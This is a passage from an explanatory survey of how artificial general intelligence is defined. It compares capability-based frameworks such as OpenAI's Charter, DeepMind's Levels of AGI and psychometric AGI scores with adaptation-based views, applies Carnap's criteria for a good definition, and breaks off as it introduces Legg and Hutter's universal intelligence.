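# Definitions of general intelligence: capability, adaptation and the artificial scientist

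## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose intelligence is not confined to one kind of task. Several AI companies have said they mean to build it, but there is no agreement on what would count as success. Some definitions are capability-based, meaning they depend on what a system can do, usually measured against people. Others are adaptation-based and depend on how a system changes to cope with what it did not know or expect. One of these requires an artificial scientist, a machine that can plan and perform useful experiments. A program that drafts contracts better than most lawyers but learns nothing from one day to the next might satisfy a capability-based definition and fail an adaptation-based one. When people claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, whether they were right depended partly on which definition they had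 in mind.

### Where the term came from

The founders of artificial intelligence in the 1950s wanted machines comparable to the human mind. According to Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), ambitious projects such as the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth-Generation Computer Systems missed their declared goals, and the field turned to practical problems and single mental functions. Critics came to call the result "narrow" AI, meaning systems that solve one type of problem at a time. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the usual example. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue that the intelligence in such a system belongs to the programmer, who worked out beforehand how to solve the problem, and that the machine applies the solution without adapting.

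The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared outside this dispute, in Gubrud's (1997) *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race among the major powers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Gubrud's definition in full in its briefing *AGI*. The definition covers AI that is at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

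About five years later, a group of AI researchers arrived at the same phrase without knowing of that paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin around 2002. Its provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Voss and Jovanović credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly. The editors rejected "strong AI", which Ray Kurzweil was using, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label for a machine that played chess as well as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

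The term AGI has two origins, with different aims. Gubrud was thinking of the jobs a system could take over. The 2002 group wanted to move away from systems that only did jobs, so Voss and Jovanović describe AGI as adaptive, with the general cognitive capabilities typical of humans.

### Dictionary definitions and working definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defines it as "the ability to solve hard problems". Legg and Hutter found that the definitions commonly treat intelligence as a property of an agent dealing with an environment, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent can adapt to different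 goals and environments. They also acknowledged that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

That concession matters less than it seems to, because definitions serve two different purposes. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, separates the dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from the working definition, which proposes how they should use it and so sets a goal for research. The dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that to decide whether a submission is in scope, but a research team that adopted it as a goal would be pursuing dozens of incompatible aims at once. Researchers therefore can't avoid having a working definition. Even those who think the discussion is a waste of time show theirs in what they choose to build and how they test it.

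Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang defines only intelligence, not AI, and that the definition is really a theory of intelligence. The objection is partly fair, but a working definition can hardly avoid some theory, since anyone who proposes one assumes that a particular feature of the mind is the one worth reproducing.

### Carnap's four tests

If no working definition is simply true, choosing between them requires some other standard. Wang borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same difficulty with "probability" in 1950. Carnap held that a scientific replacement for a vague everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. He set four requirements for a replacement: similarity to common use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

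Similarity means that the new concept should cover most of the cases the old word covered. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives an absurd example that fails this requirement. Defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would be exact, simple and easy to measure, but that time has nothing to do with intelligence. The match need not be perfect. Carnap's own example was "fish", which included whales and seals until zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. According to Wang, a definition of intelligence must apply to an ordinary human being, must not rule out animal or machine intelligence from the start, and should exclude a program that merely sorts a list.

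An exact definition of intelligence must draw a boundary between what is intelligent and what is not, or give a way to settle degrees of intelligence. Defining it through "mind" or "thinking" fails, because those words are no clearer than "intelligence". *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports the argument that exactness is an unreasonable demand because we can recognise clear cases without exact boundaries. People have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator does not, however good its arithmetic. This is true of clear cases, but the systems now in dispute are not clear cases, and to judge them we need to know which features justify our judgments about people and calculators.

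A concept is fruitful if it enters into many laws and predictions, as temperature does in physics. A concept can be measured exactly and still not be fruitful. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity precisely by a test, then dropped it after finding that it connected with nothing else. For AI, Wang adds that a fruitful definition should help engineers decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. Carnap ranked simplicity last, using it only to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the other three criteria.

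The requirements conflict, and researchers weigh them differently, so applying them will not by itself settle which definition is best, but it does show where a definition is weak. In 1923, for example, the psychologist Edwin Boring defended the definition that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Chen applies all four requirements to this definition and rejects it for both people and machines.

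A definition based on IQ does badly on similarity outside the group the tests were made for. It implies that infants, cats, dogs and anyone who cannot read the questions have no intelligence. Average scores have also risen by about 5 to 25 points a generation, more than many scholars believe intelligence itself has risen. The definition is less exact than a numerical score suggests, because the score gives a person's standing among other human test-takers. It is unclear what a score of 130 would mean for a machine, which is not part of that population. If researchers write separate tests for machines, "IQ" will have two meanings.

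Fruitfulness is the deciding criterion here. The definition has served well for people, whose scores on different subtests rise and fall together and go with school achievement. The connection breaks down for machines, because developers can build a program for the test or train a model on text that happens to contain the questions. Wang explains that the inference works for people because they start life with broadly similar abilities, so the one who solves more problems later has probably been the better learner. Computer systems have no such common starting point, and one may do very well on the test while being unable to do or learn anything else.

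Chen also faults the definition on simplicity, because an IQ score is a weighted and rescaled sum of many subtests. This seems harsh, since Boring's definition is one short sentence. The criticism hardly affects the verdict, which rests on similarity and fruitfulness.

### Five ways for a machine to resemble a mind

Carnap also found that scholars who criticised each other's definitions of probability were often defining different things. Some meant how strongly evidence supports a statement, and others meant how often an event occurs in the long run. Wang thinks something similar has happened with AI, and uses a minimal description of an agent to show it.

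An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts. Over time it receives a sequence of percepts, P = ⟨p₀, …, pₜ⟩, passes through a sequence of internal states, S = ⟨s₀, …, sₜ⟩, and performs a sequence of actions, A = ⟨a₀, …, aₜ⟩. For a chess player, the percepts are positions on the board, the actions are moves, and the states are whatever happens in between. A working definition of AI comes down to a choice of which parts must be alike in the human and the machine. Wang finds five such choices in the field, and *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) adds the kind of test that goes with each.

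| Resemblance in | What must be alike | Example | Matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Pₘ ≈ Pₕ, Sₘ ≈ Sₕ, Aₘ ≈ Aₕ | The Blue Brain project, a simulation of brain tissue | Closeness of the model to the brain |
| Behaviour | Pₘ ≈ Pₕ, Aₘ ≈ Aₕ | A chatbot built to pass as a person | The Turing test: can a judge tell it from a person in conversation? |
| Capability | pₘ ≈ pₕ, aₘ ≈ aₕ, for particular problems | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | Results on hard problems or benchmarks |
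| Function | fₘ ≈ fₕ, where a = f(p) | A program for planning or for learning from data | A checklist of cognitive functions |
| Principle | Fₘ ≈ Fₕ, where A = F(P) | NARS, Wang's own reasoning system | Agreement with a general principle of rationality |

In chess, a structural copy of a grandmaster would reproduce the activity of the grandmaster's brain during a game. The usual objection is that this confuses flying with flying like a bird. An engineer could pursue either goal, but one who thought they were the same would never design an aeroplane. A behavioural copy could work in any way internally, as long as nobody could tell its games, including its blunders, from a person's. This still ties intelligence closely to human habits and biology, and a visitor from another planet would presumably fail the Turing test. Alan Turing saw this problem. He offered the imitation game as sufficient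 evidence of thinking and allowed that a machine might think very differently from us.

Deep Blue meets the capability standard, which requires only good moves in the positions that come up. The difficulty with this standard is deciding which problems require intelligence. If all problems do, AI is another name for computer science, a conclusion some researchers have accepted. If only the problems that people alone can solve require it, each problem stops counting as soon as a machine solves it, and AI covers only what machines can't do yet.

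The last two rows of the table distinguish a function, f, from a principle, F. A function maps one percept to one action, as when a chess player looks at a position and plans a reply. Textbooks divide AI into such functions, with chapters on search, planning, learning and so on. Wang blames this division for the field's fragmentation, because teams that develop each function separately make assumptions that later prevent them from joining the parts. A principle maps an agent's whole experience to its whole course of behaviour, so it covers how the agent's chess, and everything else it does, develops from what has happened to it. Sceptics call the search for such a principle "physics envy" and doubt that anything as mixed as intelligence obeys one. Wang favours the search, but admits that most people will stay unconvinced until someone uses such a principle to build a system that is widely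 accepted as intelligent.

Wang argues that progress towards one of the five definitions need not be progress towards another, so they are neither routes to one goal nor parts of a whole that someone will eventually assemble. Even a perfect simulation of a brain, for example, would need a human body and a human past to behave like a person. The choice of definition also affects whether machines could become more intelligent than people. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, such machines are possible and perhaps inevitable, since the machines' set keeps growing while ours stays roughly the same. If it is a principle that people and machines both follow, a machine could solve far more problems than we do without having a higher kind of intelligence.

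### What a survey can settle

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis surveyed people who work on AI, hoping for a unified message on its goal and definition. Their invitation, CPS-VO's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, went out to "a cross sector of professionals". They published the survey in 2018 as *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, and Wang reports that it identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence.

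If most people who answer such a survey agree with one of the definitions, that is decent evidence that the definition is similar to common use, but weak evidence of anything else. The respondents choose to take part, so their view may not be that of the profession, and someone who agrees with one definition may also agree with its rival. On Wang's own account, a survey is the way to establish a dictionary definition. A vote cannot decide whether a working definition draws a clear boundary or leads to good research.

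A newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), has the same limits. It collected complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. When asked to choose criteria for intelligence from a list, 86% chose generalization, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning, with little difference between fields. The questionnaire briefly defined each term, describing generalization, for instance, as "successfully handling new types of data and situations", but Højer and colleagues concede that respondents may still have understood the terms differently. Supporters and opponents of capability-based definitions could choose generalization equally readily. Respondents also agreed less about measurement, with 62% saying that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

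### Three questions for every definition

Definitions of intelligence can be compared by how they would work when applied to an actual system, starting with what they measure. Suppose two systems both score 80 on an exam today, but last week one scored 80 and the other 20. A definition based on skill, meaning how well a system performs a given task at a given moment, rates them equally. A definition based on learning distinguishes between them, but applying it takes more than one exam. Wang calls testing a system once static testing, and argues that measuring intelligence requires dynamic testing, which tracks how scores change over time.

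A definition also has to specify which tasks to measure. The measurement may cover one task, such as Go, or add up scores from a chosen set of tasks, as in a decathlon. Some theorists include every problem a system could possibly solve. Others have the system learn new skills and give more weight to how it learns them than to which skills they are. Each choice introduces its own bias, and Wang concludes that no single test will settle whether a system is intelligent.

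A definition of intelligence also has to specify what counts as the system. Chen compares people with whole AI agents that have senses and can move, so that the lack of a body does not count against the machine. Voss and Jovanović set the boundary to exclude the programmer's cleverness. For a present-day model, the question is whether to include the harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools during a test. A model that fails an exam alone may pass it with a search engine and a file of notes, and whether the model passed or only the combination did depends on where the definition puts the boundary.

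## AGI as human-level performance

When Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI, they meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", point out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. The capability-based definitions now in use fill those gaps differently. OpenAI takes its tasks from the economy, and Morris and colleagues compare a system with people skilled at each task. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take their tasks from human intelligence tests.

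### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition sets three conditions but gives no way to measure any of them.

A highly autonomous system works for long stretches without a person directing it. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability and divide it into six levels, from a person working without AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but a system's owner may prefer a lower one. For example, a company might have an employee approve every payment even though its system could run the accounts alone. If "highly autonomous" describes how people use the system, it would not count as AGI while the employee had that role. It makes more sense to judge autonomy by what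 the system could do unsupervised, and a long trial in which nobody intervened would be evidence of that.

Outperforming humans could mean beating the average worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues place the Charter's definition at their second-highest level, which covers systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Employers would probably accept less, since a machine that kept books as well as the median bookkeeper, for a hundredth of the wage, would replace many bookkeepers without outperforming the good ones. The Charter's definition does not mention cost, but Hendrycks and colleagues include it in a separate concept, "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks more effectively and more cheaply than people.

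Whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" depends on how we count work. Suppose an economy has 40 desk workers earning $90,000 a year each and 60 manual workers earning $40,000 each. A system that outperforms all the desk workers and none of the manual workers covers 40% of the jobs but 60% of the wages ($3.6 million out of $6 million), so it meets the definition only if we count by wages. If we leave out physical work, it meets the definition either way. The Charter's wording doesn't exclude physical work, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI had robots in mind, since it shut its robotics division in 2021. The total value of work would also change as machines took over, because work that anyone can get done for almost nothing has little market value.

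The Charter also refers to "systems" in the plural. A thousand narrow programs, one for each occupation, might together do most paid work even if none were general. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) similarly warns that abilities shown by several AI systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

The most direct proof would be records of AI doing most jobs better than people. Morris and colleagues object to making AGI depend on actual use, because laws or ethical concerns could keep a system out of work it could do. A trial avoids that problem, and *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes one called the "Turing-AGI Test". A judge designs several days of work for either a computer or a skilled professional, with internet access, a browser and Zoom. Because the judge chooses the tasks, developers can't prepare for a published list, but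 a few days in a handful of occupations would be weak evidence of performance across most of the economy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues consider this narrower than the Charter and worry that it rewards a system for pursuing profit alone.

Morris and colleagues like that the definition in OpenAI's Charter doesn't depend on how a system works, and they accept economic value as a possible yardstick. But they object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from economic value altogether, noting that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. That is a good argument against defining AGI by revenue. It is a weaker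 argument against the Charter, which refers to the work a system can do, because an iPhone does not outperform people at most jobs.

OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the references to autonomy and work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the principles Altman published in 2026 focused less on future AGI and more on the present than the Charter had.

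### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the other is generality, or the range of tasks it can do that well. They argue that generality alone is not enough, because a model may be able to write code or do mathematics, but not reliably. This was their reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn from a few examples.

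| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
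| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a chess engine | None |

The ratings of general systems date from September 2023. Stockfish ranks above Deep Blue on performance because no human can beat it, but both chess programs are in the narrow column, and playing better chess would not move either out of it.

Morris and colleagues put the calculator at level 0 because it isn't AI, although it does arithmetic better than anyone and on performance alone would belong beside Stockfish at level 5. Their judgment must rest on how a calculator works or on what people usually call AI, yet the first of the six principles behind the grid is that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. The inconsistency matters little at the bottom of the grid, where nobody disputes the classification, but it shows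 that performance and generality together don't quite define AI.

Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at level 1, "Emerging AGI", in the general column of their grid. It reached the Competent level in some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but a system must reach that level in most tasks to be rated Competent overall. The label "Emerging AGI" can cause confusion because it applies the word AGI to a system that falls short of what most people mean by it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, reports that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of genuine AGI, although their grid has ChatGPT in the general column. Morris and colleagues consider level 2, "Competent AGI", the closest match for most earlier definitions, including Legg's.

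From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with people who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for instance, has to match that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes Competent AGI more demanding than it sounds, and hardly anyone would meet the standard. A typical accountant may be at the 50th percentile of accountants, but would not also be at the 50th percentile of translators, programmers and chemists.

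The other principles concern what to test. A system need not do physical tasks, but it must handle metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The tasks should resemble things that people value in real life. Demonstrating an ability is enough, even if nobody deploys the system.

Morris and colleagues did not build such a test. To show that a system is not AGI at a given level, they would look for tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that a system is AGI is harder. They first say they would accept one that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark, but a few sentences later they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and leave the figure to further research. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would therefore meet the first standard but not the second.

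The generality axis has only two positions, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer graded levels, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised Morris and colleagues for the two-way split. A system that is excellent at law, medicine and accounting but useless at everything else is broader than a chess program, but it can't do a wide range of cognitive tasks. A graded scale could place it between narrow and general, although someone would still have to decide how many kinds of task each grade requires.

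### Minimal AGI

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has since proposed a scale that starts lower. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, his "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Artificial superintelligence comes next. An ordinary adult meets the minimal standard by definition, but no individual has met the full one, because nobody has done everything the greatest scientists and composers did.

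To pass Legg's test for AGI, a system must first complete a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to it then spend months looking for weak points, and they must find none. This search can reveal failures that a fixed set of tasks would miss, and one clear failure would show that the system is not AGI. Finding no failures would be less conclusive, because the result depends on how inventive the teams were. The teams would also need to know which tasks typical people can do, or they might fail the system for mistakes that people make too.

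Legg's wording has varied. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, quotes him in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* as defining AGI by "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus objects that this dramatically moves the goalposts from what the two of them had publicly discussed a year earlier. Legg's more recent wording is broader: Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the launch essay by Legg and his two co-directors requires an AGI to have every cognitive ability that the human brain has. That is closer to full AGI. Legg told the Financial Times at the time that it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

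*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues for the lower standard. People are our main examples of general intelligence, so a definition that nearly all of them fail is flawed. The argument is sound if AGI means having general intelligence at all. Full AGI may still be worth naming for other purposes, such as predicting when machines could take over the work of the best scientists, but calling it "human-level" is misleading.

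### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors come from AI research, psychology and other fields, and include Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. The definition leaves out physical skill and specialised professional knowledge, so a system could meet it without being able to do most jobs.

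To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to a list of 16 broad ones by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is one of the 33 authors. They dropped six abilities from his list, such as smell and touch, as physical or sensory.

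Each of the ten is worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Supply the missing letter in "do_r" | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a set of flights and dates | 0% | 7% |
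| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
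| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues give scores on their website only for these two OpenAI models, so the 57% describes a model from 2025. It does not directly measure the systems people were arguing over in late 2026.

GPT-5's total of 57% comes from very uneven scores. It got full marks in mathematics and none in storing new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. It also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, which is worth 4 of the 10 points for retrieval. They argue that developers hide such gaps with "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of its work, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up.

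This argument is hard to reconcile with a capability-based definition, under which a correct answer should count even if the system looked it up. The paper's better argument is that rereading takes a lot of computation and stops working when a job depends on context built up over days or weeks. That failure limits what the system can do, so it should count whatever the mechanism. A workaround that held up equally well over weeks would be hard to exclude on the same grounds.

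The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in all the tested areas, which takes more than a college degree. Many graduates can't solve calculus problems or keep a musical beat, so they would presumably not meet the standard.

### Equal averages, different profiles

Suppose system A scores 60 out of 100 on all ten abilities, while system B scores 100 on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and speed, and 20 on the three kinds of memory, vision and hearing. Both average 60, which rates them as equally close to AGI, but for almost any actual job one of them is much closer to being useful. B would clearly do better on a one-hour written law exam. In a six-month court case, with new documents every week and recordings of interviews, B would keep losing track of what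 it had learned, while A would be mediocre at everything but might get through.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this problem by changing how the scores combine. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, a generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. System A gets 60 whatever the value of p, while System B gets 60 when p is 1, about 52 when p is 0.5 and 33 when p is −1. The paper compares models by the area under each one's curve over a range of values of p, which favours systems with no serious weaknesses.

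On the published figures, GPT-5's 57% becomes about 49% when p is 0.5. When p is 0 or less, it falls to zero, because one of the model's ten scores is zero. That seems too harsh for a model with full marks in mathematics, since we wouldn't say that a person with severe amnesia had no intelligence. The theory of human intelligence doesn't determine the value of p either, so the new formula replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

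Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could be misleading, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Their definition of AGI still requires 100%, however, and at that point every way of averaging gives the same answer. The choice of formula therefore affects claims about how close a system is to AGI, but not whether it qualifies.

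### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's newer framework gives no total score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

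The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues but is divided differently. Burnell and colleagues include general knowledge in memory and have no separate category for mathematics, but they add categories for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They leave speed out of the ten because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking, though they still recommend measuring it.

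They propose testing a system in three steps:

1. Give it many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and an independent auditor.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost everyone. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny of such a system, because no sample captures the full range of human ability. They don't say which profile would count as AGI.

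Most people are below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. Requiring an above-median score in every faculty is therefore too strict a test of typical human ability. The framework would be fairer if it also showed how much each person's abilities vary across the faculties.

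Many of the tests did not yet exist in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good existing benchmarks were public, so models could have seen the answers. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions.

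The two frameworks also disagree about what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues want to test a model together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and may be unable to separate them. They acknowledge that the harness then affects how intelligent the model appears, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they require that human participants get the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but a test of memory for historical events still doesn't measure memory if everyone taking it can search the internet.

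### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

The objection to IQ as a measure of machines also applies to tests of single abilities. Repeating a string of digits tests a person's limited short-term memory, but a simple program can repeat a million digits by copying them.

Reading poses a similar problem. People take in text through sight or touch, whereas a language model receives it directly as encoded units. Burnell and colleagues regard this as an easier version of reading, since the model doesn't have to find letters and words in an image. Receiving text this way also leads to mistakes that people rarely make, such as understanding a paragraph but having trouble with spelling. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page, however the AGI receives the text.

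The list of abilities comes from patterns in people's scores, and machines' scores may follow different patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found models' capabilities were closely related to how much computation was used to train them. Scores on two tests could therefore rise together because bigger models had more training, even if the tests required unrelated abilities.

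*AI Evaluation* (2014), which predates large language models, defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks, and suggests the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as one model. Testing for abilities could reveal more than testing for tasks, because the results should also apply to untested tasks. However, the tester no longer has a clear definition of the task.

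Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start with them. They also test many narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for a system to cover a weakness in one with a strength in another. This helps with the digit problem, because a program that only copies would fail nearly everything else. Their framework can't show by itself that a high score in an ability such as working memory predicts success in the jobs for which people use it.

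Morris and colleagues were more cautious in 2023. They would allow psychometric tests in an AGI benchmark only after researchers had checked that the tests suited computers, since many might not measure the intended ability or resemble real tasks. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect the faculties they list to matter, but agree that the empirical work remains to be done. The obvious study would score many models on each faculty and check whether, for example, a low planning score predicts failure in long projects better than scores for other faculties do. Until someone does this, a cognitive profile is good evidence of how a model performs on the tested tasks but weaker evidence of the abilities those tasks are meant to measure.

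### Choices of weight and category

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, praises the psychometric approach for building on a century of test construction and for specifying exactly which people it compares machines with. But it says the theory of human intelligence behind the approach can't justify how Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests, the weight they gave each ability or the score they set for certifying a system as AGI. It says anyone using the approach should disclose such choices.

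When abilities are weighted equally, the total score depends on how they are divided. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which gives them 20% of the total. Combining them would leave nine abilities weighted at about 11% each, and GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 61%. GPT-4's would rise by less than one point, because its memory scores were closer to its other scores.

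Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. This is a fair reply to a demand for the correct weights, since no single set is correct. For the same reason, readers shouldn't infer much from a difference of a few points between two models.

A list of human abilities may also leave out abilities that humans don't have. Burnell and colleagues mention systems that perceive through lidar, which measures distance with laser light, or generate images directly. They call their list a starting point that they expect to revise. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that theirs is incomplete too, and that their sample questions are in English and not culturally neutral. These limitations matter less for a definition of human-level AI, which is what both groups want, than for a definition of intelligence in general. A machine with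 extraordinary non-human abilities could score badly on both lists, which would correctly show that it falls short of human-level performance but not that it is unintelligent.

### Training for the test

Once developers know what is on a test, they can train for it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises an argument by François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies sometimes train on questions very similar or identical to those in a test.

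In their defence, Hendrycks and colleagues say they have defined tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and can reword a question or substitute a similar one to see whether the score drops. Solving all the printed examples would not prove that a system could do the task. But two graders may give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable, which makes the scores less exact than a percentage seems.

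Burnell and colleagues rely on secret questions and outside auditors, while Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding new tasks to. Secret questions prevent a system from memorising answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of puzzles of the same type. New types of task are a better safeguard because developers can't know what to prepare for. A system that kept passing them would have shown ability beyond the skills it was trained on.

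All three groups test for learning. Morris and colleagues call it essential to generality, because nobody can prepare a system for every possible use in advance. Burnell and colleagues treat it as a separate faculty and say that AI systems should be able to retain new knowledge and skills over time, whereas many current ones learn only in training or within a single session. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10% of the total score to storing new information and 1% to inferring an unstated rule from feedback, so a system that could do neither could still score 89%. They would not call that system AGI, and would point to the gap in its profile. Someone who defines intelligence by adaptation would say that these two abilities are most of what the test should measure.

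## Intelligence as success in many environments

A list of human abilities isn't a fair test of a machine whose abilities are unlike ours. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that doesn't use people as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed ten psychologists' definitions into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula that gives a single score to any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program.

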